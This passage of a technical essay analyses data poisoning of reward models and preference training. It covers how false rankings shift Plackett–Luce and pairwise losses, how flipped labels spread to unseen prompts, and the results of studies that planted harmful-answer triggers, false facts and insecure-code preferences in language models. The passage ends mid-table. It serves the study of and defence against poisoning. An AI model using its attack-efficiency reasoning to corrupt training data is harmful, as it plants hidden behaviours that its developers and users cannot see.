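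Longer lists help an attacker who needs to flip a fixed number of pairs. Ten reversed rankings of nine responses produce 360 false pairs, and it would take 60 reversed rankings of four to produce as many. An attack that needs a few hundred flipped pairs might therefore need only a handful of false rankings, if those pairs can be arranged into rankings.

The two rates can also diverge when lists differ in length. If every pair has the same weight and the attacker reverses the rankings,

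$$\text{share of pairs} = \text{share of rankings}\times\frac{\text{pairs per corrupted list}}{\text{average pairs per list}}.$$

Suppose half the lists have four responses and half have nine, so the average list gives 21 pairs. An attacker who reverses 1% of the rankings, all of them long, corrupts 1% × 36/21, or about 1.7% of the pairs. If all the reversed rankings are short, the share is only 0.3%. The attacker's advantage from choosing long lists grows when those lists are rare. If only one list in ten has nine responses and the rest have four, the average is nine pairs, and reversing 1% of the rankings can corrupt 4% of the pairs. With lists of four to nine responses, the share of pairs corrupted is less than six times the share of rankings reversed.

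The same applies to annotators. In the evenly mixed dataset, a dishonest contractor who supplies 2.5% of the rankings, all of them long, supplies about 4.3% of the pairs.

InstructGPT's loss gives every ranking equal weight if the division by k(k−1)/2 uses each list's own length. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the division this way, and notes that prompts with more responses would otherwise contribute more to the total loss. 1% of the rankings then carries 1% of the weight, whatever their lengths.

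However, if every list has equal weight, each pair counts for more in a short list. A pair has 1/6 of the weight of a list of four, but only 1/36 of the weight of a list of nine. An attacker who moves the last response to first place corrupts half the weight of the short list and 22% of the weight of the long one. Equal weighting therefore removes the advantage of long lists for full reversals, but makes short lists the better target for smaller changes.

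Ties give the attacker another small advantage. An honest annotator who thinks that two of four responses are equally good and the other two equally bad supplies four pairs after ties are dropped, while a false ranking without ties supplies six. If each pair has the same weight, the false ranking counts one and a half times as much as the honest one. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs its ranking supplies would remove this difference, but dividing by k(k−1)/2 would not.

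### How hard does a false ranking pull?

Developers can also fit the Plackett–Luce likelihood to the whole ranking, which changes how strongly a false ranking affects each response. The pull on a response is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to its score, so training raises the score when the pull is positive.

Under full breaking, the pull on response i is

$$\sum_{j\text{ below }i}\sigma(u_j-u_i)\;-\sum_{j\text{ above }i}\sigma(u_i-u_j).$$

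The response gains more from a win, and loses more from a loss, when the model gave that outcome a low probability. Under Plackett–Luce, a response gains 1 when the annotator picks it. At every choice where it is still available, including the one it wins, it loses an amount equal to the model's probability that it would be picked. The last-ranked response is never picked from a group, so it has only losses.

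The following figures are a direct calculation from these formulas, not a published result. They assume four responses with equal scores.

| Place in the ranking | Plackett–Luce | Full breaking | Full breaking, divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.75 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| Second | +0.42 | +0.5 | +0.08 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Fourth | −1.08 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

Full breaking treats the top and bottom of the ranking symmetrically. Plackett–Luce pulls harder on the bottom, because the first response is removed after winning one choice, while the last is included in every choice and loses each one. The difference grows with the length of the list. With nine responses at equal scores, the first has a pull of +0.89 and the last −1.83 under Plackett–Luce, compared with +4 and −4 under undivided full breaking.

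When the scores are unequal, the first-place response pulls by at most 1 under Plackett–Luce, however low the model scores it. Under undivided full breaking, it can pull by up to k−1, because it can win k−1 pairs despite its low score. The last-place response can pull by up to k−1 under both methods. Plackett–Luce therefore limits the effect of falsely promoting a bad response more tightly than the effect of falsely demoting a good one.

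For nine responses, comparing the limit of 1 under Plackett–Luce with the limit of 8 under full breaking exaggerates the difference. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant doesn't change where it is lowest, so only relative pulls matter. It is fairer to compare each pull with the pull at the same place when all scores are equal. If an attacker puts a hopeless response first, its pull rises from 0.89 to almost 1 under Plackett–Luce, an increase of about an eighth, and nearly doubles from 4 to almost 8 under full breaking. If the attacker puts an outstanding response last, its pull more than quadruples under Plackett–Luce and again nearly doubles under full breaking.

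In a linear reward model, the pull on θ is the sum of the responses' feature vectors, each multiplied by the pull on that response. The example again has a single feature, how detailed a response is, and four responses with the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. Honest annotators always rank more detailed responses higher. At θ = 0, the reward does not depend on detail. Both log-likelihoods have a single peak, so the trained model gives more detailed responses higher rewards exactly when the total pull at θ = 0 is positive. The last two columns show what share of the rankings an attacker must falsify to reduce that total to zero.

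| Ranking, by detail | Pairs flipped | Pull, Plackett–Luce | Pull, full breaking | Share needed, Plackett–Luce | Share needed, full breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (honest) | 0 | +3.00 | +5.00 | | |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (reversed) | 6 | −3.00 | −5.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 3, 2, 1 (worst moved to first) | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 100% | 83% |
| 2, 1, 0, 3 (best moved to last) | 3 | −1.33 | −1.00 | 69% | 83% |

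The two partial attacks flip the same number of pairs and affect full breaking in the same way, but they affect Plackett–Luce differently. When the attacker moves the worst response to first place, the annotator's first choice is false, but the next two are honest and exactly cancel it. When the attacker moves the best response to last place, it remains available for all three choices and loses each time. The numbers would differ with other features, but here neither loss is better against both attacks.

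Even under full breaking, the number of flipped pairs is an imperfect measure of damage. Swapping two neighbours in the honest ranking flips one pair and lowers the pull on θ by 1. Moving the worst response to first place flips three pairs and lowers the pull by 6, twice as much per flip on average, because some of the flipped pairs contain responses that differ a lot in detail.

### Which loss is more robust?

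Zhu and colleagues give the best theoretical comparison of the two losses, which assumes honest data. They prove that, in the directions the data cover, both losses give estimates that approach the true θ as the number of rankings grows. Full breaking wrongly assumes that the pairs are independent, but it still works because the Plackett–Luce model implies the Bradley–Terry probability for every pair. The paper's error bounds shrink with the square root of the number of rankings, not pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts as one observation although it yields 36 pairs.

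Unlike the bound for full breaking, the bound for the full likelihood also grows with the square of k. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is because the proof is loose. They show that with enough data, the full likelihood has lower variance than full breaking. They also simulated 10 to 500 rankings of four and nine responses with random three-dimensional features. As the number of rankings grew, the full likelihood gave smaller errors than full breaking, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine.

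This result doesn't show which loss is more robust, because low variance on honest data and resistance to false data are different properties. For example, the average of a set of normally distributed measurements varies less than their median, but one false measurement can move the average by any amount while barely affecting the median. The full likelihood has lower variance because it assumes that the whole ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model, and a false ranking violates that assumption.

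In the example with one feature, the estimate with lower variance can also be the one that a false ranking moves farther. Suppose honest annotators don't care about detail, so the true θ is 0 and all 24 orders are equally likely. In a large sample, the full-likelihood estimate has about 6% lower variance than the full-breaking estimate. Yet adding a single ranking of the form 2, 1, 0, 3 moves the full-likelihood estimate about twice as far as the full-breaking estimate. Adding 0, 3, 2, 1 instead doesn't move the full-likelihood estimate at all, but it moves the full-breaking estimate as far as the first ranking did.

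Katkuri and colleagues offer some practical evidence, though their experiment didn't include an attacker. They trained reward models on rankings from GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, and used them to teach a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. For each task and each list length from three to five, they compared Plackett–Luce with full breaking, using five training runs for each. The largest gap was on the button task with five images, where the robot succeeded in 26% of trials with Plackett–Luce and 7% with full breaking. That difference was barely significant before correction for the nine comparisons (p = 0.045) and not significant after it (p = 0.405). They see it as cautious support for keeping the whole ranking, but with five runs per condition it could easily be chance. Luna surely made mistakes, but they didn't vary how many, so the results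 can't show how either loss performs as errors increase.

Their results also suggest that the pairs within a ranking are much less useful than the same number of separate comparisons. One version of the training used four separate pairs per step, and another used four rankings of five images, which full breaking turned into 40 pairs. The success rates on the three tasks were 89%, 39% and 38% with four pairs, and 89%, 47% and 7% with 40. These averages are very uncertain, but using ten times as many pairs brought no clear benefit.

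Katkuri and colleagues also cite two earlier results that seem to conflict. According to their summary, Lee, Yi and Oh found that breaking rankings into pairs can be faster and work better in practice than Plackett–Luce, even though both use the same rankings. They say that *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that Plackett–Luce is strictly more robust than Bradley–Terry.

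But Xu and Kankanhalli use "robust" in a different sense. They ask how much one of a model's predicted probabilities changes when another changes slightly. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 98% of the time and that C beats B 2% of the time. It must then give A and B even odds. If the first probability rises to 99%, the predicted probability that A beats B jumps to 67%. This is a weakness when preferences are nearly unanimous, and a false label could cause such a change. However, they start from the change in probability and don't examine how many false rankings would cause it under either loss.

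A direct test would train a reward model with each loss on the same rankings and increase the share of false ones in steps. It would need to test promotions and demotions separately, because in the one-feature example Plackett–Luce does better against promotions and full breaking does better against demotions. A test that mixed them could find no difference between the two losses even though they fail in different ways.

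## How does a false comparison affect prompts that were never labelled?

A false comparison can change a reward model's scores for prompts that no annotator has seen, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If every response had its own free score instead, the comparison would have no effect outside its own prompt. When the reward is linear in fixed features, a short formula approximates the change in scores on other prompts. The formula is less reliable for neural networks, and experiments on language models have found that the effect spreads to other prompts almost completely in some cases and hardly at all in others.

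### Free scores keep prompts apart

Annotators rarely compare responses to different prompts, so when each response has its own free score, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per prompt, and no score appears in more than one term. Reversing a label changes only the term for its own prompt, so the scores that maximise the other terms stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues observe that most theoretical work on ranking deals with what they call the tabular case, in which the rewards of different responses are uncorrelated. A false label on one prompt then has no effect on other prompts, and honest labels on those prompts can't correct it.

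### From a flipped label to an unseen pair

In a linear reward model, an honest comparison with feature difference v adds $-\sigma(-\theta^\top v)\,v$ to the gradient of the training loss. Reversing the label replaces v with −v, so the comparison now adds $\sigma(\theta^\top v)\,v$. The change is

$$\sigma(\theta^\top v)\,v+\sigma(-\theta^\top v)\,v=v,$$

because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by v, whatever the current value of θ. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves the same result for DPO with log-linear policies, where the shift is βv, and builds its attacks on it.

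Before the flip, the gradient is zero at the fitted θ. After the flip it equals v at that point, so training settles somewhere else. To first order, the parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta\approx -H^{-1}v,\qquad H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,v_iv_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the outcome of comparison i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the feature difference of an unseen pair is z, its score gap changes by

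$$z^\top\Delta\theta\approx -z^\top H^{-1}v.$$

A false comparison has a large effect on an unseen pair if that pair differs in the same features as the falsified pair and the model was trained on little other data about those features.

Suppose a dataset has 80 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in feature A, and 20 between responses that differ by one unit in feature B. The labels are balanced, so the response with more of the feature wins half the time and both weights are 0. Every $p_i$ is 1/2, and H is diagonal with entries 80/4 = 20 and 20/4 = 5. An attacker flips one label so that the response with more of the feature wins instead of losing.

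| Flipped label | New wins and losses | Change in weight of A | Change in weight of B | Change for an unseen pair that differs by 3 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A comparison | 41–39 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| One B comparison | 11–9 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.60 |

The exact changes in the weights are log(41/39), or 0.050, and log(11/9), or 0.201, so the approximation is very close. A change of 0.60 moves the unseen pair from even odds to a 65% preference for the response with more B. Each flip corrupts 1% of the pairs, but flipping a B label changes B's weight four times as much because only a quarter as many comparisons determine that weight.

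A false label can also change the weight of a feature on which its two responses don't differ. Suppose the 20 B comparisons are instead between responses that differ by one unit in both A and B. Flipping one of the 80 labels about A still raises the weight of A by 0.05. The 20 mixed comparisons are still balanced, so the two weights must add up to zero, and the weight of B falls by 0.05. The reward difference for an unseen pair that differs only in B therefore moves in the opposite direction to the false label. The feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an inner product of zero, so this effect comes from the inverse Hessian.

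Even with linear rewards, the approximation gets worse when labels are nearly unanimous. If the response with more B wins 18 of 20 comparisons, the formula predicts that one flip will move the weight by 0.56 in either direction. Turning a win into a loss actually lowers the weight by 0.46, and turning a loss into a win raises it by 0.75. If the response with more B wins all 20 without false labels, the estimated weight is infinite, and a single false label lowers it to log 19, about 2.9.

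### What changes in a neural network

For any differentiable reward model, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that a flip shifts the gradient by

$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

With linear rewards and fixed features, the gradient difference for the falsified pair is v. In a neural network it depends on the current parameters, so the same false label can push them in different directions early and late in training. The first-order effect on an unseen pair has the same form as before, with the two pairs' gradient differences in place of v and z. The unseen pair's reward difference is likely to change if its gradient difference is similar to that of the falsified pair.

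A small network shows how two pairs of responses can affect each other even if the responses in each pair differ in a separate input. Let the reward be $a(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, with all three parameters equal to 1. The responses in the first pair differ by one unit in $x_1$, and those in the second differ by one unit in $x_2$, so both score gaps are 1. Training then takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the first pair only.

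| Label on the first pair | Gap of the first pair | Gap of the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| False | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The false label reduces the second gap because it reduces $a$, which both pairs share. It also reduces $b_1$, which changes the learned feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. A linear model with a separate weight for each input would have left the second gap at 1.

Longer training could undo this damage. If the data include enough honest comparisons of responses that differ in $x_2$, training to the minimum loss would raise $b_2$ and fully restore the second gap. InstructGPT's reward model was trained for only one pass over its data, so real training may stop well before these corrections are complete. The formula with the inverse Hessian assumes that training reaches the minimum, and in this network $H$ has no inverse. Doubling $a$ and halving both $b_1$ and $b_2$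 leaves every reward unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes similar limits for neural policies trained with DPO. The gradient shifts apply only at one setting of the parameters. A setting where the corrupted gradient is zero need not be the global minimum, because the loss isn't convex. A small remaining gradient also doesn't guarantee that training ends nearby, since that guarantee requires the loss to curve upwards by some minimum amount in every direction. The identity is therefore exact for a neural network's gradient, but it doesn't determine the network that training produces.

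### Estimating the spread with influence functions

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For each training comparison d, they estimated its effect on the loss over a separate set of trusted comparisons:

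$$I(d)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(d).$$

A positive value means that the training comparison makes the model worse at predicting the trusted comparisons. The calculation is the same as for an unseen pair, except that it measures the effect of changing how much the training comparison counts instead of flipping its label. In the balanced example, removing one B comparison moves the weight of B by about 0.10, half as far as reversing its label does.

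Min and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and the trusted set had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and short. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user, and the trusted set had 171 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and not sycophantic.

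A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Chance would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60%. So the estimated effect of a label on other prompts helps identify false labels. However, the reversed labels all followed one simple rule, and the researchers built the trusted set to expose it. When they took the trusted comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the figure fell to 62%. A defender who doesn't know what an attacker wants would have trouble choosing the right trusted comparisons.

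The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues asked people to review the 100 original labels with the most harmful influence on the trusted set of short responses. The reviewers judged 47 of them to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels.

These results don't show that influence functions accurately predict the size of an effect. The reward model had 42 million trainable parameters, too many to compute and invert the Hessian, so the researchers used an approximation that averages many simple inverses instead of inverting the average. Its worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Nobody knows the actual error, because calculating exact values for a model of this size would take too much computation. Finding false labels only requires ranking labels by influence in roughly the right order. When the researchers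 reversed the labels with the most harmful estimated influence and retrained the model, its accuracy on the trusted sets improved. This suggests that the estimates get the direction of the effect right, but the researchers had used the same sets to choose the labels.

### How far poisoned preferences spread in language models

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted behaviour spreads to wordings absent from the poisoned data. Each poisoned pair combined a violent request with an angry message, which served as the trigger, and the label favoured a harmful response over a safe one. After training, the researchers attached new angry messages to violent requests and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer. For comparison, they poisoned other models using a single rare word as the trigger, as Rando and Tramèr had done earlier. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B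 gave harmful answers after DPO. The poison rate is the share of preference pairs that were poisoned.

| Trigger in the poisoned pairs | 1% poison, same trigger | 1% poison, new angry messages | 10% poison, same trigger | 10% poison, new angry messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 71% | 48% | 87% | 51% |
| Random selection of angry messages | 67% | 62% | 83% | 63% |
| Representative selection of angry messages | 69% | 72% | 86% | 86% |

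With a representative selection, new messages led to harmful answers as often as those in the training data. This was an easy test, because most of the new messages were about the same situations as the training messages and differed only in style. But messages about entirely new topics led to harmful answers just as often, 87% of the time at 10% poison.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the spread to gradient similarity. They show mathematically that the effect of the poisoned pairs on a target group of prompts is proportional to the average of $g'^\top H^{-1}g$, where g is the gradient difference of a poisoned pair and g′ is that of a pair from the target group. They chose the representative messages by the similarity of their text embeddings, assuming that similar embeddings lead to similar gradients. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

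The percentages need some caution because the comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model. When the trigger was a rare word, the poisoned pairs contained no angry messages, yet 48% of the requests with angry messages still got harmful answers. Ten times as much poison raised this by only three percentage points. The model may be more likely to give harmful answers to angry requests even without poisoning. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence of spread than the percentages themselves.

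Dutta and colleagues also tested training with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. At a 10% poisoning rate, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 75% of requests with new angry messages, compared with 49% when the trigger was a rare word. This is their most relevant result for reward models, but it measures the language model's answers, not the reward model's scores.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found much weaker spread with DPO. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs with prompts about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without it. They measured how often the trained models volunteered negative views of AI when answering new prompts about AI.

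| Model | Poisoned training pairs where the preferred response was more probable, before DPO | After DPO | New answers with a negative view, before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned almost all the false preferences, but their outputs rarely reflected them. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO only compares two responses. For instance, a model could give the preferred response a probability of one in a million and reduce the other's from two in a million to one in ten million. It would then have learned the preference, but would still almost never write either response.

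Wu and colleagues measured preferences only on the poisoned training pairs, so they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models memorised those pairs without extending the preference to new prompts. To test this, they would have to compare the probabilities the models assign to similar pairs of responses to new prompts. They also ran each configuration only once, so the difference between the two models could partly be due to chance.

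A difference in training may explain why the two papers disagree. Dutta and colleagues used the poisoned data for DPO and also for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly to write the chosen text. Wu and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on clean data and poisoned only the DPO stage. The behaviours tested also differ, with one being answering a harmful request and the other adding an opinion that nobody asked for. The high rates in *GREAT* therefore can't be attributed to the false preferences alone.

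How much spread researchers find also depends on how they test for it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on a model's answers. The user asked the model to give one of two statements at random, then upvoted false statements about an invented animal, the "wag". These votes made up 10% of 2,000 training examples. The researchers mostly trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs of answers.

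They then asked multiple-choice questions about the wag, without the instruction to choose at random. The model gave the false answer 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. When the training prompts also included a direct question about the animal, the figure was 65%. This fits the idea that a false label spreads more easily to similar prompts.

When the researchers asked the same kind of question without answer options, however, the model went back to its original answer. Even with a larger dataset in which half of the 10,000 examples were false, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Choosing between two statements is close to what a reward model does, while an open question requires the model to produce the false statement. But votes for insecure code did affect open-ended answers, and 60% of the model's solutions contained the security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that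 it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

With DPO, they reported much smaller effects for the invented animal, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The 11% is far below the 51% and 65% reported with KTO, although they call the results comparable. The smaller DPO effects agree with the weak spread that Wu and colleagues found.

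### When honest labels dilute a false one

Shared parameters also let honest labels on other prompts outweigh a false one. Suppose that with honest labels, the response with more B wins 16 of the 20 comparisons, which gives a weight of log 4, about 1.39. If an attacker turns one of those wins into a loss, the weight falls to log 3, about 1.10. The model still scores the response with more B higher, even in the pair with the false label. With free scores, the model would rank that pair wrongly because the other comparisons could not correct the error.

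Honest comparisons reduce the effect of a false label only if they are related to it. In the balanced example, one false B label among 100 comparisons moves the weight of B by 0.20. Adding 900 honest, balanced comparisons about A lowers the poison rate from 1% to 0.1%, but the weight of B still moves by 0.20. Adding 80 balanced comparisons about B instead lowers the poison rate only to about 0.6%, but reduces the movement to 0.04. The poison rate of a whole dataset can therefore be a poor guide to the damage on a particular kind of prompt.

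More data helps only if the attacker's share of the relevant comparisons falls. Two false labels among 20 balanced B comparisons change the count to 12–8, and ten among 100 change it to 60–40. The weight of B moves by 0.41 in both cases.

Hillel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted false financial news. With no poisoned examples, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time, because it already made mistakes on such questions. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones from a general preference dataset, it did so 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that the clean feedback is "largely orthogonal" to the false examples and so can't cancel them, just as comparisons about A can't correct the weight of B.

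They didn't measure the gradients, so this remains a hypothesis. They could test it by adding the same number of honest examples about financial news. If the hypothesis is right, those examples should weaken the attack far more than general feedback does.

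## What replaces the comparison graph when responses are described by features?

The covariance matrix of the feature differences replaces the graph Laplacian, and directions in feature space replace cuts. An attacker on rank aggregation looks for a cut that few comparisons cross, so an attacker on a linear reward model looks for a direction along which the two responses differ in few comparisons. If the model has few features and varied data, the responses differ along every direction in many comparisons, and the model can withstand more corruption than rank aggregation on a sparse graph. If it has as many features as comparisons, a single false label can make the true reward unidentifiable.

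### From edges to feature differences

The Laplacian L of a comparison graph is the sum of $(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$ over all comparisons. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the items' feature vectors. A comparison of i with j then has the feature difference $v=\Phi^\top(e_i-e_j)$, and for N comparisons

$$N\Sigma=\sum vv^\top=\Phi^\top L\,\Phi,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, use a matrix of this form to study how many survey answers it takes to learn a person's preferences. L depends only on which items people compared, and Φ converts it into information about features. In the earlier example with three items and the single feature of detail, the three-by-three Laplacian becomes the number 8, because each of the eight comparisons varied by one unit.

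The other graph quantities have counterparts too. In the table, $L^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of L, which acts as an inverse on scores that sum to zero.

| On a graph | With features | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, $L$ | $N\Sigma$ | How much data there is on each combination of scores or weights |
| Spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $N\Sigma$ | How much data there is in the worst-covered direction |
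| Effective resistance, $(e_i-e_j)^\top L^\dagger(e_i-e_j)$ | $z^\top(N\Sigma)^{-1}z$ for any pair with feature difference z | How uncertain the gap between two items is |
| Leverage of a comparison, the effective resistance of its own pair | $v^\top(N\Sigma)^{-1}v$ | How much the fitted gap depends on that comparison's own label |
| Comparisons that cross a cut | Comparisons with $h^\top v\neq 0$ | Which data would reveal a shift across the cut, or a change of weights along h |

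The comparison graph must be connected when each item has a free score, but Li and Xu write that with features "connectivity alone is no longer decisive". They give an example with four items whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare item 1 only with item 2, and item 3 only with item 4. If item 2 beats item 1 nine times in ten and items 3 and 4 are even, the two feature weights must add up to log 9 and be equal, so each is log 3. The model then predicts that item 2 beats item 3 three times in four, although no chain of comparisons links them. Preference data have the same structure, with each prompt as a separate piece of the graph.

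Li and Xu prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when no combination of features is constant within every connected piece of the comparison graph. Prompt length fails this test because it is the same for every response to a given prompt. A reward model can't learn its weight, but the weight makes no difference when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The weights can also be unidentifiable when the graph is connected. For example, three items have at most two independent feature differences, which can't determine three weights.

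The smallest eigenvalue measures how close the data come to failing. In the earlier example, where only 50 pairs link two groups of 50 items, the spectral gap is 2 and every other nonzero eigenvalue is at least 50. The weak direction raises every score in one group and lowers every score in the other, so it corresponds to the sparse cut.

Directions in feature space don't match cuts perfectly, because a one-unit shift across a cut changes the gap of every crossing comparison by exactly one, while a shift along a direction can change each gap by a different amount. The eigenvalue measures the sum of the squares of these changes, so a thousand comparisons that each change by 0.01 add only 0.1 in total, while a single comparison that changes by a full unit adds 1.

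### Poor coverage with honest labels

Reward models can be badly wrong in poorly covered directions even if nobody has tampered with the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that if Σ is invertible and all labels are honest, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2N}}$$

with probability at least 1−δ. Here θ* is the vector of true weights, d is the number of features, C is a constant, and γ gets smaller as the largest possible reward grows. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the pairs that annotators compared. The guarantee is therefore an average over pairs like those in the training data.

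For any other pair, with feature difference z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error by the right side times $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$. In the earlier example with 80 comparisons about feature A and 20 about feature B, this factor is 1.1 for a pair that differs by one unit in A and 2.2 for a pair that differs by one unit in B. The factor for B rises to 10 if only one comparison in a hundred is about B, and if none is, the data put no limit on the error.

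Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many honest comparisons there are. The loss occurs because some responses rarely appear in the data and have estimates that are too high. If the estimates include a penalty for uncertainty, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

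On a graph, effective resistance plays the same role. Treat each comparison as a wire with a resistance of one ohm. In the chain where annotators compared A with B four times and B with C four times, the resistance is 1/4 for each of those pairs and 1/2 between A and C. Four direct comparisons of A with C would lower the last figure to 1/6. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that for n items the error in the gap between i and j is at most of order

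$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2(L)},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance and $\lambda_2(L)$ the spectral gap. This holds for any fixed graph whose spectral gap is much larger than $(\log n)^2$, provided the true scores stay within a bounded range.

The resistance term can differ greatly between pairs in the same graph. Suppose two popular items are each compared 100 times with each of 1,000 other items, and there are no other comparisons. The resistance is 0.00002 between the popular items and 0.01, or 500 times as much, between any two of the others. The other term in the bound is the same for all pairs and limits the theorem's guarantee for the popular pair. The comparison graph for preference data is in separate pieces, so its spectral gap is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

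The feature version still gives a finite resistance for such data. In the example with detail as the only feature, the resistance is 1/8 between A and B, 1/2 between A and C, and 9/8 between C and the unseen response D. In the comparison graph, nothing connects D to the other responses, so its resistance to them is infinite.

### Leverage and the effect of one flip

*Effective Resistances, Statistical Leverage, and Applications to Linear Equation Solving* (2010) gives a short proof that an edge's leverage is its effective resistance multiplied by its weight, which here is the number of comparisons on that pair. A single comparison has leverage between 0 and 1, where 1 means no other data help determine the gap. The leverages of all comparisons sum to the number of free parameters, which is n−1 for a connected graph and d for a linear reward model whose weights are identifiable. In the linear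 model, the average leverage over N comparisons is therefore d/N. Each of the eight comparisons has leverage 1/4 in the chain and 1/8 with the shared feature.

Leverage is closely related to the effect of a false label. The previous section showed that flipping a label on a pair with feature difference v changes that pair's reward gap by about $v^\top H^{-1}v$, where H is like NΣ but weights each comparison by p(1−p). On graphs, Han and colleagues show that the same expression is the variance of the estimated gap, if the graph is well enough connected. One flip therefore moves the pair's gap by about the square of the gap's standard error. With 20 balanced comparisons about B, the standard error of B's weight is 0.45 and a flip moves the weight by 0.20. With 80 about A, the standard error is 0.22 and a flip moves the weight by 0.05. An attacker needs two or three flips to move B's weight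 by one standard error, and four or five to move A's.

In rank aggregation, a flipped label changes no other gap by more than the gap of the falsified pair, to first order. This follows from the maximum principle for electrical networks, which Han and colleagues use: when current flows between two points, no other pair of points has a larger voltage difference. The result does not carry over when responses are described by features. In the previous section's example, flipping a B label changed the gap of an unseen pair three times as much as the gap of its own pair. Checking only the falsified pair can therefore underestimate the damage to a reward model.

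### A majority in every direction

The cut theorem of Agarwal and colleagues has a counterpart for features. The condition below and the counts based on it are new derivations, not published results.

As in the cut theorem, suppose every comparison has an exact label. An honest label equals the true log-odds $\theta^{*\top}v$, and a corrupted label can have any value. A comparison varies in the direction h if $h^\top v\neq 0$. The true weights are identifiable, whatever the false labels, if and only if

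$$\#\{\text{honest comparisons that vary in } h\} > \#\{\text{corrupted comparisons that vary in } h\}\quad\text{for every direction } h\neq 0.$$

To see why this is enough, take any other weights θ′ and let h = θ′ − θ*. A comparison that doesn't vary in h has the same log-odds under both sets of weights. Among the comparisons that do vary, every honest one agrees with θ* and disagrees with θ′. At worst, every corrupted one agrees with θ′. Since most of these comparisons are honest, the true weights θ* agree with more labels than any other weights do.

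The condition is also necessary, for the same reason as in the cut theorem. If corrupted comparisons make up at least half of those that vary in some direction h, the attacker can give them the labels that θ* + h would produce, and no method can tell whether the true weights are θ* or θ* + h.

With one indicator feature per item, this becomes the cut theorem. Raising the scores of a group S by the same amount is a direction, and the comparisons that vary in it are those that cross the cut between S and the other items. More complicated directions add no further requirements. Any change in scores divides the items into groups whose scores change by the same amount. A comparison that varies in this direction joins two groups, so it crosses the cut around each of them. Adding up these cuts counts every such comparison twice, so if honest comparisons have a majority across each cut, they also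 have a majority in total. Raising all the scores equally affects no comparison, so that direction can be ignored.

### Counting tolerable corruptions

If an attacker can choose any m comparisons to corrupt, more than 2m comparisons must vary in every direction. Suppose the feature differences are in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. At most d−1 of them can then fail to vary in a given direction, and the true weights are safe if

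$$m<\frac{N-d+1}{2}.$$

The table shows what this means for 1,000 comparisons.

| Features | Corrupted comparisons that the model can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 495 |
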